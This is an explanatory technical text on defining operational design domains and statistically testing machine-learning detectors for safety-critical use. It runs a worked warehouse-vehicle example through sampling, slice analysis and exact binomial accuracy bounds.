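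Weather and light cannot be described with such simple geometry. Cappi and colleagues suggest translating weather into image properties such as contrast and brightness, each with a range and, where applicable, a distribution. Developers have to justify the translation because the image properties may not match the weather conditions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the boundaries of a system's ODD do not always align with the boundaries that matter for the model's data. For instance, two aisles with the same light level produce different images if one has a white floor and the other a black one.

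Cappi and colleagues first limited their scope to a single, fully visible runway, partly because an object detector cannot easily tell which of two parallel runways is the right one. They later limited it to clear daylight because the tool that produced their synthetic pictures could not simulate bad weather or realistic nights. The daylight restriction was based on the available data, not on when aircraft need to land. They eventually added a second image generator, which made this restriction unnecessary. Until then, the designers of the whole landing system would have had to decide whether a daylight-only function was still worth having.

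### Sorting data by its position in the scope

Road-vehicle developers usually build an ODD from driving scenarios. For aircraft products, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, propose starting from the data that a component can encounter. Their approach is meant to support the process standard that SAE and EUROCAE are developing, and it has four steps:

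1. Engineers list environmental parameters (such as air temperature), operational parameters (such as altitude) and system health parameters (such as whether a sensor has failed). They give each a range and, where relevant, a distribution.
2. They allocate part of the aircraft's operating domain to the machine-learning component. The trained model inside the component may get a smaller part.
3. They sort the data into categories by its position relative to these boundaries.
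4. For each category, they analyse what could go wrong and choose requirements and countermeasures.

The paper illustrates this with a component for use during takeoff. The component's scope covers airspeeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. There is too little takeoff data from below sea level to train a model, so the model's scope starts at 0 feet. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff. If the product is supposed to serve them, the specification should have set a higher limit, perhaps Mach 0.5.

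| Category | Position relative to the scope | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside, away from the limits | An ordinary takeoff |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 feet |
| Corner case | Several parameters at their limits | Mach 0.4 at 0 feet |
| Outlier | Outside | A cargo aircraft at Mach 0.5 |
| Inlier | Outside, but a data error makes it look as if it is inside | 20,000 feet recorded as 2,000 |
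| Novelty | Inside the listed ranges, but outside if the list included a missing parameter | A takeoff in unusually warm air |

The novelty category is the most troublesome. The same airspeed corresponds to a lower Mach number in warm air, so a model that isn't given the temperature receives an ordinary pair of numbers and gives an answer suited to different conditions. Kaakai and colleagues warn that monitoring may not detect such cases during operation. Engineers would have made temperature a parameter if they had known that it mattered and could be measured.

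The flight envelope is an illustration, and Kaakai and colleagues do not measure whether this sorting makes a component safer. They expect validation to come from committee consensus and, eventually, endorsement by regulators. They report that practitioners were trying the approach on real applications, including airborne collision avoidance.

### Deriving the conditions from recorded data

Experts may know the limits of each parameter but not how the parameters interact. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, therefore compute the boundary from recorded situations:

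1. They separate records that belong in the scope from any that are known to lie outside it. They set some of the in-scope records aside for calibration and remove near-duplicates from the rest.
2. They give each remaining in-scope record i a function αᵢ(x), which is 1 at the record itself and falls towards 0 with distance. It falls more slowly where records are close together, so isolated records have little influence.
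3. They combine these functions into a score for any situation x: α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x)). A situation close to at least one record gets a high score.
4. If a known outside record scores too high, they shrink the functions responsible until it no longer does.
5. They use the calibration records to set a minimum score for membership. With a budget of 10%, a new in-scope record has at most a 10% chance of falling below the minimum, provided that it comes from the same source as the calibration records.

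The researchers tested the method on artificial shapes and on data from two experimental collision-avoidance systems, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres. Because they knew the true scope of both systems, they could check the result on a million points for each. More than 99% of the points that the method placed inside the scope belonged there. With the 10% budget, however, it identified only 59% of the in-scope points for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of the scope.

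They also compared their method with a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the records. In a region they had deliberately excluded, the hull wrongly accepted 55% of the points. The new method accepted 4%, and about 0.6% after they marked points from the region as outside.

These results support using the method to draw a cautious boundary around known situations, but they do not show that the component works well inside it. Christensen and colleagues point out that the derived ODD shows where data is dense, and that it includes any unsafe conditions in the records. If the warehouse vehicle often drove through a dim corner where its detector performs badly, that corner would become part of the scope. The researchers also did not test the effect of mislabelled records or of changes between development and operation.

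### Completeness and representativeness

Once the scope is fixed, developers have to check the test data against it. Under the draft aviation definitions that Cappi and colleagues quote, a data set is complete to the extent that it covers the ODD according to specified criteria. It is representative if it covers the full range of each parameter and its values occur in the specified proportions.

Completeness is easy to check for a conventional aviation database. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) gives the example of a database that must contain every runway and taxiway in France. A trained model usually has infinitely many possible inputs, so developers need a sampling criterion instead. They might divide each parameter's range into bins and require at least one example in every bin, or in every pair of bins.

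Representativeness is harder to establish, and the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists both proving it and quantifying it as open challenges. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, propose a method for single parameters. Developers first set a target share P(x) for each bin x, preferably from real-world data, otherwise from simulations, physical reasoning or expert judgement. They then compare it with the actual share Q(x) in the data set by calculating the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

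D = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x)).

D is zero when the shares match. EASA sets no thresholds, but Stefani and colleagues suggest treating values below 0.05 as excellent and values of 0.5 or more as a failure. Suppose 40% of a warehouse's encounters fall outside the bounded scope in typical operation, but 80% of those in the test set do. D would then be 0.6 · log(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.8), or about 0.38 with natural logarithms, which counts as poor on their scale.

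Stefani and colleagues tried their method on existing simulation data from the same two kinds of collision-avoidance system, with 1.97 million rows for each. For the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, the data filled about 90% of the bins, but its divergence from the target distribution was 1.04. Most values were within 500 feet of zero, while the target distribution was much wider. Data can therefore fill most of the bins without matching the target's proportions. This mismatch doesn't establish that the data would misrepresent real air traffic, because the target was an expert assumption and the simulations weren't designed to be representative.

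The result also depends on the measure used. EASA's guidance mentions the chi-squared test, but with so many rows the test rejected even the time to closest approach, whose distribution was almost exactly as intended. Stefani and colleagues therefore added Cramér's V, which adjusts for the number of rows, and by that measure the altitude data were good. That rating deserves caution because the published results for the time to closest approach appear inconsistent. By the paper's formula, the published V of 0.0013 corresponds to a chi-squared value of about 3 at most, but a rejection with 100 bins requires more than 120.

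### Why the two requirements pull apart

Developers need enough examples of each rare situation to guarantee a level of accuracy that covers it, and data with realistic proportions to estimate expected accuracy. The *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021) recommends that developers represent every operational situation sufficiently and evaluate performance with conditions in the proportions expected in operation. These recommendations conflict if the developers have only one data set of limited size.

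In the warehouse test, 300 of the 12,000 encounters inside the bounded scope involve a crouching person, which is 2.5%. If the makers want 3,000 such encounters to support a guarantee for this slice, and want to keep the proportions realistic, they would have to record about 200,000 encounters in total, ten times as many as they have. Staging 2,700 more encounters with crouching people would be much cheaper. But crouching people would then make up about 20% of the in-scope data, so the makers would have to reweight the results or keep the staged encounters separate to estimate expected accuracy. Staged encounters support the guarantee only if the people in them crouch in the same sorts of places and positions as real workers.

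### What a list of conditions can miss

Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, object that people describe a scope in human terms, while a model processes arrays of numbers. Fog is difficult for people but may not be the main difficulty for a model. In one of their examples, a detector identified street art on a building as a bus, an error that no limit on rain or light would have prevented. They think adding more conditions and test cases closes a few more gaps at best and may create false confidence.

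Open environments make this worse because new things can appear while every parameter stays within its range. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) calls it impossible to enumerate every conceivable driving situation, and ISO accepts that no practical ODD will cover every attribute or occurrence in the target domain. Suppose the warehouse workers receive new winter coats with large hoods. Light, distance and occlusion are all within limits, but the detector has never processed an image of such a coat. Kaakai and colleagues call this novelty data.

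One reply is that an average bound does not require a list of everything that affects the model. If the makers sample real encounters from inside the scope, hoods, unusual postures and other unlisted factors appear about as often as they do in operation, and any misses they cause are counted. The bound becomes doubtful when the mix changes, for instance when everyone gets a new coat, so the reply is good for a stable workplace but weak for a public road. Because the bound depends on the mix, a scope statement should record where and when the makers collected the test data, as well as the permitted ranges.

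Ryan and McDermid propose examining the model to find out where it works, then adding safeguards for the cases where it doesn't, though they are unsure how feasible this is. Cappi and colleagues suggest a more limited version for runways, in which experts sort the features of a picture into essential ones (such as the runway markings), helpful ones (such as a control tower) and irrelevant ones (such as the colour of the vegetation). Developers could then use explanation methods to find out which features the model relied on, and treat any reliance on vegetation as a bias to remove.

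Another approach comes from chemical risk assessment, where researchers give a model an applicability domain. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (Kaindl and Kramer, 2020) recommends it for safety-critical systems in general. A model may interpolate between known cases but not extrapolate beyond them. Its false-positive and false-negative rates must stay below specified limits inside the domain, and it may give no answer outside it. This links the scope to what the model has learned, which partly addresses the objection. But the paper is a proposal without an experiment, and it is hard to tell whether a picture of a hooded person lies "between" pictures of other people. Christensen and colleagues' method measures distance between a few parameters, which is much easier than comparing pictures.

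Developers can also check the list against recordings. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two coverage measures by de Gelder and colleagues. The first measures how much of the ODD the recorded scenarios cover, and the second measures how much of the recorded data the defined scenario categories cover. If 3% of the recordings from the warehouse fitted no category, the makers would know that their description was incomplete. They would learn about the coats this way only after coats had been recorded and somebody had noticed that they mattered.

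### A scope statement for the warehouse detector

The makers of the warehouse vehicle could define "good light and little occlusion" as follows. All the values are invented.

| Element | Condition |
|---|---|
| Task | Report a person in the picture from the forward-facing camera |
| Component | The fixed version of the detector used in the test |
| Place | Indoor aisles with a level, dry floor |
| People | Adults who are standing, walking or crouching |
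| Light | At least 150 lux at floor level |
| Distance | 1 to 12 m from the camera |
| Occlusion | Shelves, pallets or other people hide no more than a quarter of the person |
| Vehicle speed | Up to 1.5 m/s |
| Forbidden combination | Driving towards an open outside door in daylight, even if all other conditions hold |
| Picture | Average brightness of 60 to 190 on a scale from 0 to 255; full height of the person at least 60 pixels |
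| Usage mix | The proportions in the 12,000 in-scope test encounters, including 2.5% crouching persons |

Some of these conditions are easier to check than others. The owner can measure the light in an aisle before a vehicle drives there. Occlusion is harder to check because it depends on where a person is, and the vehicle cannot measure how much of a person is hidden if it has not detected them. Testers can determine afterwards which encounters were in scope, but the owner needs a practical substitute for measuring occlusion, such as keeping pallets behind a marked line.

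The makers also have to fix the boundary before they look at the results. If they moved it after seeing where the misses occurred, they could exclude a few places where misses happened by chance and make the remaining scope look more accurate than it is.

Before any allowance for sampling error, narrowing the scope raises the measured accuracy from 99.70% to 99.95% and cuts the miss rate to one sixth of its previous value.

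The scope excludes 40% of encounters, which include 54 of the 60 misses. If the vehicle drives the same way outside the scope, the guarantee does not cover those misses. The owner could ban the vehicle from dim and cluttered areas, but people would then have to move the pallets there. The vehicle could instead drive more slowly in those areas. At half speed, its total driving time would rise by 40% if they account for 40% of the distance. Better lamps might cost less than either option, and they would bring more of the warehouse into the scope without changing the detector.

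## Test results from typical operation

The makers of the warehouse vehicle counted 60 missed people in 20,000 encounters, which gives their detector an expected accuracy of 99.70%. Counting errors is the usual way to estimate expected accuracy, and it requires no theory of how the model works. However, the result depends heavily on the sample and can hide situations in which the detector performs badly.

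### From a sample to an estimate

An estimate takes four steps:

1. Decide what counts as one case. For the vehicle, this is an encounter with a person, which may include many pictures.
2. Draw cases at random from ordinary operation, and keep them out of the training data.
3. Have people determine the correct answer for each case.
4. Run the fixed version of the component, with the settings it will have in use, and count the errors.

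In the second step, somebody has to search the recordings for people without using the detector. If the makers used the detector to pick out the recordings that contain people, the sample would leave out the people it missed.

According to *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), simple random sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate in operation, so the estimate would be right on average over many repetitions. It is also inefficient, because most encounters are easy and reveal no errors. Testers can instead draw more of the cases they expect to be difficult and correct for this with the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator:

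error rate = (1/n) · Σ eᵢ · Op(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Here n is the number of test cases, eᵢ is 1 if the component gets case i wrong and 0 otherwise, Op(xᵢ) is the probability that the case occurs in operation, and q(xᵢ) is the probability that the testers would draw it.

This correction recovers the 0.3% miss rate from the test in which the makers drew 80% of their encounters, instead of the usual 40%, from outside the bounded scope. Out of 20,000 encounters, they would expect 108 misses outside the scope and 2 inside it. They count each miss outside the scope as 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and each miss inside it as 0.6/0.2 = 3, which gives 54 + 6 = 60 weighted misses. However, the result for the bounded scope now depends on two misses that count triple, so one more miss by chance would change it noticeably. Both versions of the test need confidence bounds to show how far chance could have moved the estimate.

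### Cases that are not independent

If the same few workers appear repeatedly in a sample of 20,000 encounters, the average is still unbiased, but it is less certain than it would be with 20,000 independent encounters.

Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination at the Operating Point*, measured this effect in face recognition. One widely used test set, IJB-C, allows about 15.6 million comparisons between pictures of different people, and testers count how often a system wrongly accepts two of them as the same person. But the set contains only 3,531 people, so each takes part in thousands of comparisons. The researchers repeatedly resampled the people and measured how much the error rate varied. At a rate of one false match per million, the comparisons were equivalent to only about 2.7 million independent ones. A common rule of thumb requires at least ten expected errors behind a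 published rate. The effective count gives only 2.7 expected errors, too few to meet this rule, although the nominal count gives 15.6.

Industrial data can be even more repetitive. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Computer Vision Model Generalization in Warehouse Facilities*, tested models for detecting deformed forks on lifts in Amazon warehouses. Their sample from one warehouse had 1,089 pictures of only 20 forks. They calculate that a second picture of a fork would correct 92.6% of false alarms. This assumes that errors on two pictures of the same fork are independent, which is doubtful if an unusual background or odd reflection caused the first error.

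### Labels and reused data

A miss is counted only if somebody knows a person was there. If the labellers overlooked 60 people whom the detector also missed, the detector's true miss rate would be about 0.6%, twice the published figure. This is a realistic concern because someone crouching in a dim corner is hard for labellers to see, too.

*SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much label errors can affect test scores. The researchers checked a public set of 33,771 pictures for training detectors to find landmines on the ground, and found missing labels, labels on empty ground and badly placed boxes. They relabelled everything by hand and trained five detectors on the new labels. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. The same detections on the test pictures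 had a mean score of 87.5% with the new labels and 43.0% with the old ones. The effect would be smaller for a data set with fewer mistakes, but even a few mistakes matter when testing a claim of 99.7%.

The test cases also have to be new to the model. Dai and colleagues tested a face recognition model on a collection in which, by their audit, 88.6% of the people also appeared in the model's training data. When they removed those people from the test, the share of genuine matches that the model rejected rose by a factor of 3.6 at a false match rate of one in 10,000, and by a factor of 13.9 at one in a million. Removing the same number of people at random had no such effect. Such a large overlap is unusual, but the audit also flagged 14.3% of the people in the IJB-C test set. The publishers of the training data had tried to remove everyone in that set. Manual checks suggest that the true figure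 is about 10%.

Test results become less reliable if developers repeatedly use the same pictures, even if those pictures were never in the training data. If they tried 50 versions of the detector on the same 20,000 encounters and kept the best, its score would partly reflect luck. The National Academies recommend that a separate verification team specify and collect its own data for each component.

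### Weak slices behind the average

Even with a sound sample, correct labels and new cases, the test result is an average, which can hide differences between groups. To measure these differences for pedestrian detectors, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. They grouped the pedestrians by posture, the direction they faced and which joints were hidden. A detection counted if the detector's confidence score was at least 0.25. On average, the detectors missed 22.5% of the pedestrians.

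| Slice | Compared with | Additional misses, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Legs straight and together | Legs apart or bent | 6.8 |
| Side view | Back view | 6.3 |
| Side view | Front view | 3.0 |
| Lower-body joint hidden | Same joint visible | 21.1 |
| Upper-body joint hidden | Same joint visible | 12.2 |
| Part of the head hidden | Same part visible | 4.7 |

People seen from the side are often crossing the vehicle's path. In a warehouse, a pallet in front of a person hides the ankles and knees, which are among the joints that impaired detection most when hidden. The differences hardly changed when Khoshkdahan and colleagues excluded pedestrians who were small in the picture. *Occlusion for Free* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another detector and data set, where the detector missed 27% of largely hidden pedestrians and 3% of visible ones.

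Some weak slices are common. Three quarters of the pedestrians had straight elbows, and the detectors' miss rate for them was on average 4.9 percentage points higher than for pedestrians with a bent elbow. Collecting more pictures of unusual situations would therefore not find or fix every weakness.

The results also depend strongly on the minimum confidence score at which a detection counts. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues raised this minimum from 0 to 0.75, the best detector's miss rate rose from 1.2% to 10.8%, and another's rose from 7.2% to 60.6%. The warehouse vehicle's makers therefore have to test the detector at the same threshold that the vehicle uses for braking.

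A test can also leave out a slice altogether. Researchers usually compare pedestrian detectors on a "reasonable" subset of the CityPersons data set, which includes only people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) points out that this can exclude somebody standing directly in front of the vehicle. In the results it compiles, two detectors had miss rates of 8.7% and 8.8% on the usual subset (averaged over several false-alarm levels), but 32.6% and 43.9% for people less than 65% visible. The paper proposes a separate score for clearly visible people within the braking distance, which is about 22 m for a car at 30 km/h.

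### CUBICS: one estimate per situation

If accuracy varies this much, one solution is to estimate it separately for each situation and then combine the results. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, developed a method for this. They divide the operational design domain into situations such as "fog at dawn or dusk". For a situation with r successes and s failures, they estimate the accuracy as

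(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

Each estimate starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so a situation without data gets 50%. Its uncertainty is 2 / (r + s + 2), where r and s are the numbers of observed successes and failures. This value is 1 without data and approaches 0 as data accumulates. If the situation can't be identified with certainty, the system splits the evidence according to the probability of each situation. For example, a miss with an 80% probability of having happened in fog and a 20% probability of having happened in clear weather counts as 0.8 of a failure for fog and 0.2 for clear weather.

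Herd and colleagues first simulated eight situations with known failure rates, and after 5,000 cycles their estimates were close to the true values. They then trained a detector on BDD100K, a large collection of pictures taken from cars, and applied the method to its results on 10,000 validation pictures. Accuracy here means recall, the share of people that the detector finds.

| Situation | People | Found | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
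|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures together | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The problem in fog is not visible in the overall recall, which would have risen by only 0.07 percentage points if the detector had found all 22 people there.

Twenty-two people are too few to estimate the recall in fog precisely. The estimate falls to 22% with a pessimistic starting assumption instead of the neutral one, and rises to 28% with an optimistic one. The poor result is still unlikely to be a coincidence, because a detector with a true recall of 65% would find five or fewer of 22 people less than once in 10,000 samples. However, that calculation treats the people as independent cases, and several may have been in the same picture. Herd and colleagues suggest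 either restricting use in such conditions or collecting more data there first.

The single figure for the component is an average across situations, weighted by how often each one occurs. It was again 65.3%, because the weights came from the same pictures. Its uncertainty was 21 times that of the simple overall count, because it reflects both the small amount of data in some situations and doubt about how common each situation is. The weighting would make more difference if a manufacturer replaced the frequencies in BDD100K with those of the place where people will use the product.

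The method has several limitations, most of which Herd and colleagues acknowledge. The number of situations multiplies with every new condition, so a realistic scope would include many situations with hardly any data. Within each situation, the method assumes a constant failure rate and gives old evidence the same weight as new. It counts missing a distant person the same as missing one directly ahead. It also depends on correct information about the conditions. When the researchers deliberately labeled some clear-weather results as fog, the estimate for fog became too optimistic.

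For the crouching people in the warehouse test, the method would give 301/302, or 99.67%, with an uncertainty of 0.007. This is more cautious than the 100% from the raw count, but it is a central estimate, so the true accuracy could well be lower.

### When the mix of situations changes

Separate estimates also make it possible to predict what happens when operations change. Suppose the warehouse moves much of its work to the dim loading bay, and the share of encounters outside the bounded scope rises from 40% to 80%. The detector misses 0.05% of people inside the scope and 0.675% outside it, so its new miss rate is

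0.2 · 0.05% + 0.8 · 0.675% = 0.55%.

The same detector's expected accuracy has fallen from 99.70% to 99.45%. The makers saw the same 0.55% error rate when they oversampled difficult encounters, but the test design caused it then, and they were right to correct it. It is now the expected error rate in the warehouse, so weighting the results by the old mix would be a mistake.

In a medical example from the National Academies, a system trained on images from a university hospital may later serve a very different group of patients, such as veterans or people in rural areas. If cases that were rare at the hospital are common among the new patients, the system makes more errors.

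### When the pictures change

The calculation for the loading bay works only if the miss rates inside and outside the scope stay the same. They may change, for instance if the workers get new winter coats or the vehicle moves to another building. Reweighting the old results then cannot give the new accuracy, because the old sample contains no pictures of the new coats or building.

Lekhak and colleagues trained 35 versions of nine types of detector on pictures of replica landmines in Italy. They then tested them on new pictures from Italy and from the United States, where the ground, the camera angle and the look of the mines differed. Every detector scored lower in the United States. The best one in Italy scored 0.908, but most models of its family scored below about 0.53 in the United States. The detector that scored best in the United States, at 0.799, had scored 0.880 in Italy, so a buyer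 who chose by the Italian scores would not have picked it. It also had the highest recall in the United States, 67.5%, so it missed about a third of the mines.

Liu and colleagues had a similar experience with the lift forks. In the laboratory, three models scored between 94.9% and 96.1% for locating the parts of a fork. In a working warehouse, they raised false alarms on 6.6%, 36.6% and 96.8% of the pictures, so similar laboratory scores did not mean similar results on site. The two sets of figures measure different things, because in the warehouse a further program judged the spacing of the parts. For each model, the published accuracy and false-alarm rate add up to 100%, which implies that no fork in the warehouse sample was defective. The test therefore did not measure how often the models miss defects.

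Comparisons between data sets can exaggerate the effect of a new environment. *SPARC* (2026) cites an industrial inspection model that scored 99.1% on a standard benchmark and 71.0% on one with changed backgrounds, lighting and viewpoints. The two benchmarks also contain different objects and defects, which may explain part of the gap. However, controlled comparisons within the second benchmark showed that new viewpoints substantially reduced performance.

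For a safety function, the kind of error also matters. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a detector whose developers set its thresholds on familiar data. When they tested it on a different data set, it failed mostly by missing objects, and they had no guarantee of its miss rate under the new conditions. The owner of a warehouse vehicle with the same weakness would get little warning, because a missed person triggers no alarm.

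### Accuracy targets for each scenario

The National Academies conclude that current machine-learning components do not meet safety-critical standards. They say the components rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance under all operating conditions. They call for redesigning the components to keep a verified level of accuracy throughout their operational domain.

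The proposal starts with a catalogue of scenarios that together cover the domain. For each scenario, the developers train the component on increasing amounts of data and plot its accuracy. They use this learning curve to choose an accuracy target and estimate how much data they need to reach it. The target depends on the cost of the data and on how hard it would be for the rest of the system to handle the component's errors. The permitted error rate is lower in scenarios where an error would cause more severe harm, and developers can use training methods that penalise those errors more heavily. The verification team then measures the error rate in every scenario.

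Suppose the makers of the warehouse vehicle find that the miss rate outside the bounded scope falls by a third each time they double the number of training pictures from dim and cluttered places. Two doublings would bring it from 0.675% to 0.3%. If quadrupling the pictures would cost more than better lamps, they might set a less ambitious target and buy the lamps.

The studies of pedestrians and fog support the diagnosis, since the average hid large differences between slices. There is less evidence for the proposed remedy, which the National Academies present as promising but without reporting a trial of a component built this way. The remedy also shares a difficulty with CUBICS, because a catalogue detailed enough to expose every weak slice would have too many scenarios to test, while a short one would average over weak slices again. Even with scenario targets, developers would still need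 the operational profile to calibrate the component's own estimates of uncertainty and to calculate how many errors to expect in total.

### What the expected figure is good for

Expected accuracy is the right figure for estimating totals. Suppose a company operates 50 of the vehicles for 4,000 hours a year each, and each vehicle encounters one person per hour. At a miss rate of 0.3%, the company should expect 600 misses in 200,000 encounters. If one miss in 1,000 injures somebody, that is 0.6 injuries a year. The mix of situations after the move to the loading bay would raise these figures to 1,100 misses and 1.1 injuries. These calculations are valid even if the misses are not independent, because the expected number of misses is the same either way. Dependence only makes the actual number vary more from year to year.

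A more careful estimate would use a separate injury risk for each slice, since missing a distant person who is walking away is rarely harmful. An insurer could use the resulting total. A guaranteed minimum accuracy would be less suitable because it is deliberately pessimistic and would usually lead to an overestimate of harm.

The same method works for false alarms, but the sample has to include driving through empty aisles. If each vehicle stops needlessly once every 40 hours, the fleet will make 5,000 needless stops a year. At 30 seconds each, they will take up about 42 hours of driving time, which the company can compare with the cost of a better detector.

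Expected accuracy can also help a buyer choose between designs, provided that the testers use the same sample for each design and the buyer's own profile. For example, a rival detector might miss 0.02% of people inside the bounded scope and 0.9% outside it. Its overall miss rate in the original warehouse would be 0.37%, so the first detector would be better there. The rival would be better in a building where fewer than about 12% of encounters fall outside the scope.

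These totals don't show how the risk is distributed among the workers. The detector misses 0.675% of encounters with someone who always works outside the bounded scope, 13.5 times the rate for a colleague who always works inside it.

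## Lower bounds on accuracy from test counts

The warehouse detector found all 300 crouching people inside the bounded scope, but a detector that misses one in 200 has a 22% chance of the same result. To turn a test result into a guaranteed accuracy, testers calculate the lowest accuracy at which the component would still have a reasonable chance of doing this well. The calculation treats the component as a black box, so unlike a generalisation bound it doesn't depend on the type of model. It requires only that the test encounters are independent, come from the scope in realistic proportions and were not used in training.

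### Tests without a miss

Let p be the detector's true miss rate. The chance that it finds one person is 1 − p, so the chance that it finds all n people in a test is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 300 and a miss rate of 2%, this is about 0.2%, so the perfect result practically rules out such a detector. Testers choose a small probability δ of being wrong, usually 5%, and find the miss rate at which a perfect result has exactly that probability:

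(1 − p)ⁿ = δ, so p = 1 − δ^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so at 95% confidence the limit is close to 3/n. For the 300 crouching people, the limit is 0.99%, so the makers can guarantee an accuracy of about 99.0% for this slice.

If the true miss rate were above the limit, a perfect result would occur less than 5% of the time. The method therefore produces a false limit in at most 5% of tests. To claim a 95% probability that this particular detector's miss rate is below the limit, the makers would also have to say what they believed about the detector before the test.

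### Tests with some misses

The same reasoning works when the detector misses somebody. The chance of k or fewer misses in n encounters is

Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i encounters are the misses. Testers raise p until this chance has fallen to δ. The result is the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound, and for k = 0 it is identical to the zero-failure formula.

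Within the bounded scope, the detector missed 6 of 12,000 people, or 0.05%. If its true miss rate were 0.08%, it would have a 16% chance of missing six or fewer. At a true rate of about 0.099%, that chance falls to 5%, so the makers can guarantee an average accuracy of 99.90% within the scope, with 95% confidence. This leaves them no margin, because a seventh miss would have lowered the guaranteed accuracy to 99.89%.

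For all 20,000 encounters, which include 60 misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is 0.37%, only about a quarter more than the measured 0.30%. Inside the scope, the limit is nearly twice the measured rate. The relative uncertainty depends mainly on the number of misses, so in a test of a given size it is larger for better detectors.

A common shortcut uses the normal distribution instead. It gives a limit of 0.084% for 6 misses in 12,000, which is too favourable, and a limit of zero for 0 misses in 300. The shortcut is unsuitable for the small numbers of misses that good safety components produce.

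Testers can also use the exact bound to plan a test. The table shows roughly how many encounters they need at 95% confidence.

| Accuracy to guarantee | No misses | 1 miss | 6 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 470 | 1,200 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 11,800 |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 118,000 |

Each additional nine of guaranteed accuracy requires ten times as many encounters. If the makers staged enough encounters to include 3,000 with crouching people and the detector missed nobody, they could guarantee 99.9% accuracy for that slice.

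### Twenty slices at once

Suppose the makers divide the scope into 20 slices and publish a minimum accuracy for each. If each minimum has a 5% chance of being too high and the slices have separate test data, the chance that at least one is too high can reach 64%. A buyer who relies on all 20 needs 95% confidence that none of them is too high.

The simplest solution is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of slices, so each of the 20 slices gets a δ of 0.25%. The probability that at least one limit is false cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, which is 5%, so all 20 limits hold together with at least 95% confidence. For crouching people, the limit on the miss rate becomes 1 − 0.0025^(1/300), or 1.98%, and the guaranteed accuracy falls from 99.0% to about 98.0%.

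After the correction, about 600 encounters without a miss would be enough to restore the 99.0%. Collecting enough encounters for every slice is much harder than making up for the correction. To guarantee 99.9% for all 20 slices, the makers would need about 6,000 encounters per slice without a miss, or 120,000 in total, which is six times the size of their whole test.

If the minimum accuracy for every slice were at least 98.0%, a buyer with many crouching workers could rely on 98.0%, while a buyer whose mix of slices resembled the makers' could use the 99.90% figure.

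The 98.0% is low because there were only 300 encounters with crouching people, too few to show whether they are as easy to detect as others or up to 20 times harder. It isn't evidence that the detector is worse at finding them. At the average miss rate inside the scope, the makers should expect only 0.15 misses in 300 encounters, so a perfect result was likely.

### From an integrity level to a required accuracy

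To decide whether 99.90% is enough, the makers need a required value. IEC TS 62998-1, a technical specification for sensors that protect people, contains a way to derive one. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, propose using it for machine learning because a trained model, like a sensor, gives outputs that vary with its surroundings. The probability P of a safe output has to satisfy

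P > 1 − L/D,

where L is the permitted number of dangerous failures per hour and D is the number of demands per hour. A component that fails on a share 1 − P of its demands has D · (1 − P) dangerous failures per hour, and the formula keeps this below L.

The specification defines six performance classes. The last column below adds the number of independent trials without a failure that would support each class at 95% confidence.

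| Performance class | Required probability | Failure-free trials |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 − 2.4 × 10⁻³ | 1,250 |
| B | 1 − 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| C | 1 − 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million |
| D | 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 12 million |
| E | 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 million |
| F | 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 billion |

Morikawa and Matsubara match SIL 3 to class E, which permits one dangerous output in 40 million. IEC 61508 limits a SIL 3 function to one dangerous failure per 10 million hours, so the class E figure corresponds to four demands per hour. A fleet of 50 warehouse vehicles that together have 200,000 encounters a year would need 600 years to collect 120 million encounters.

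The warehouse vehicle would be far from the target even at SIL 1. That level allows one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, so with one encounter per hour the detector would need an accuracy above 99.999%. To show this, the makers would have to record 300,000 encounters without a miss. Their present upper limit on the miss rate, 0.099%, is about 100 times too high. As before, this calculation pessimistically treats every encounter as a demand.

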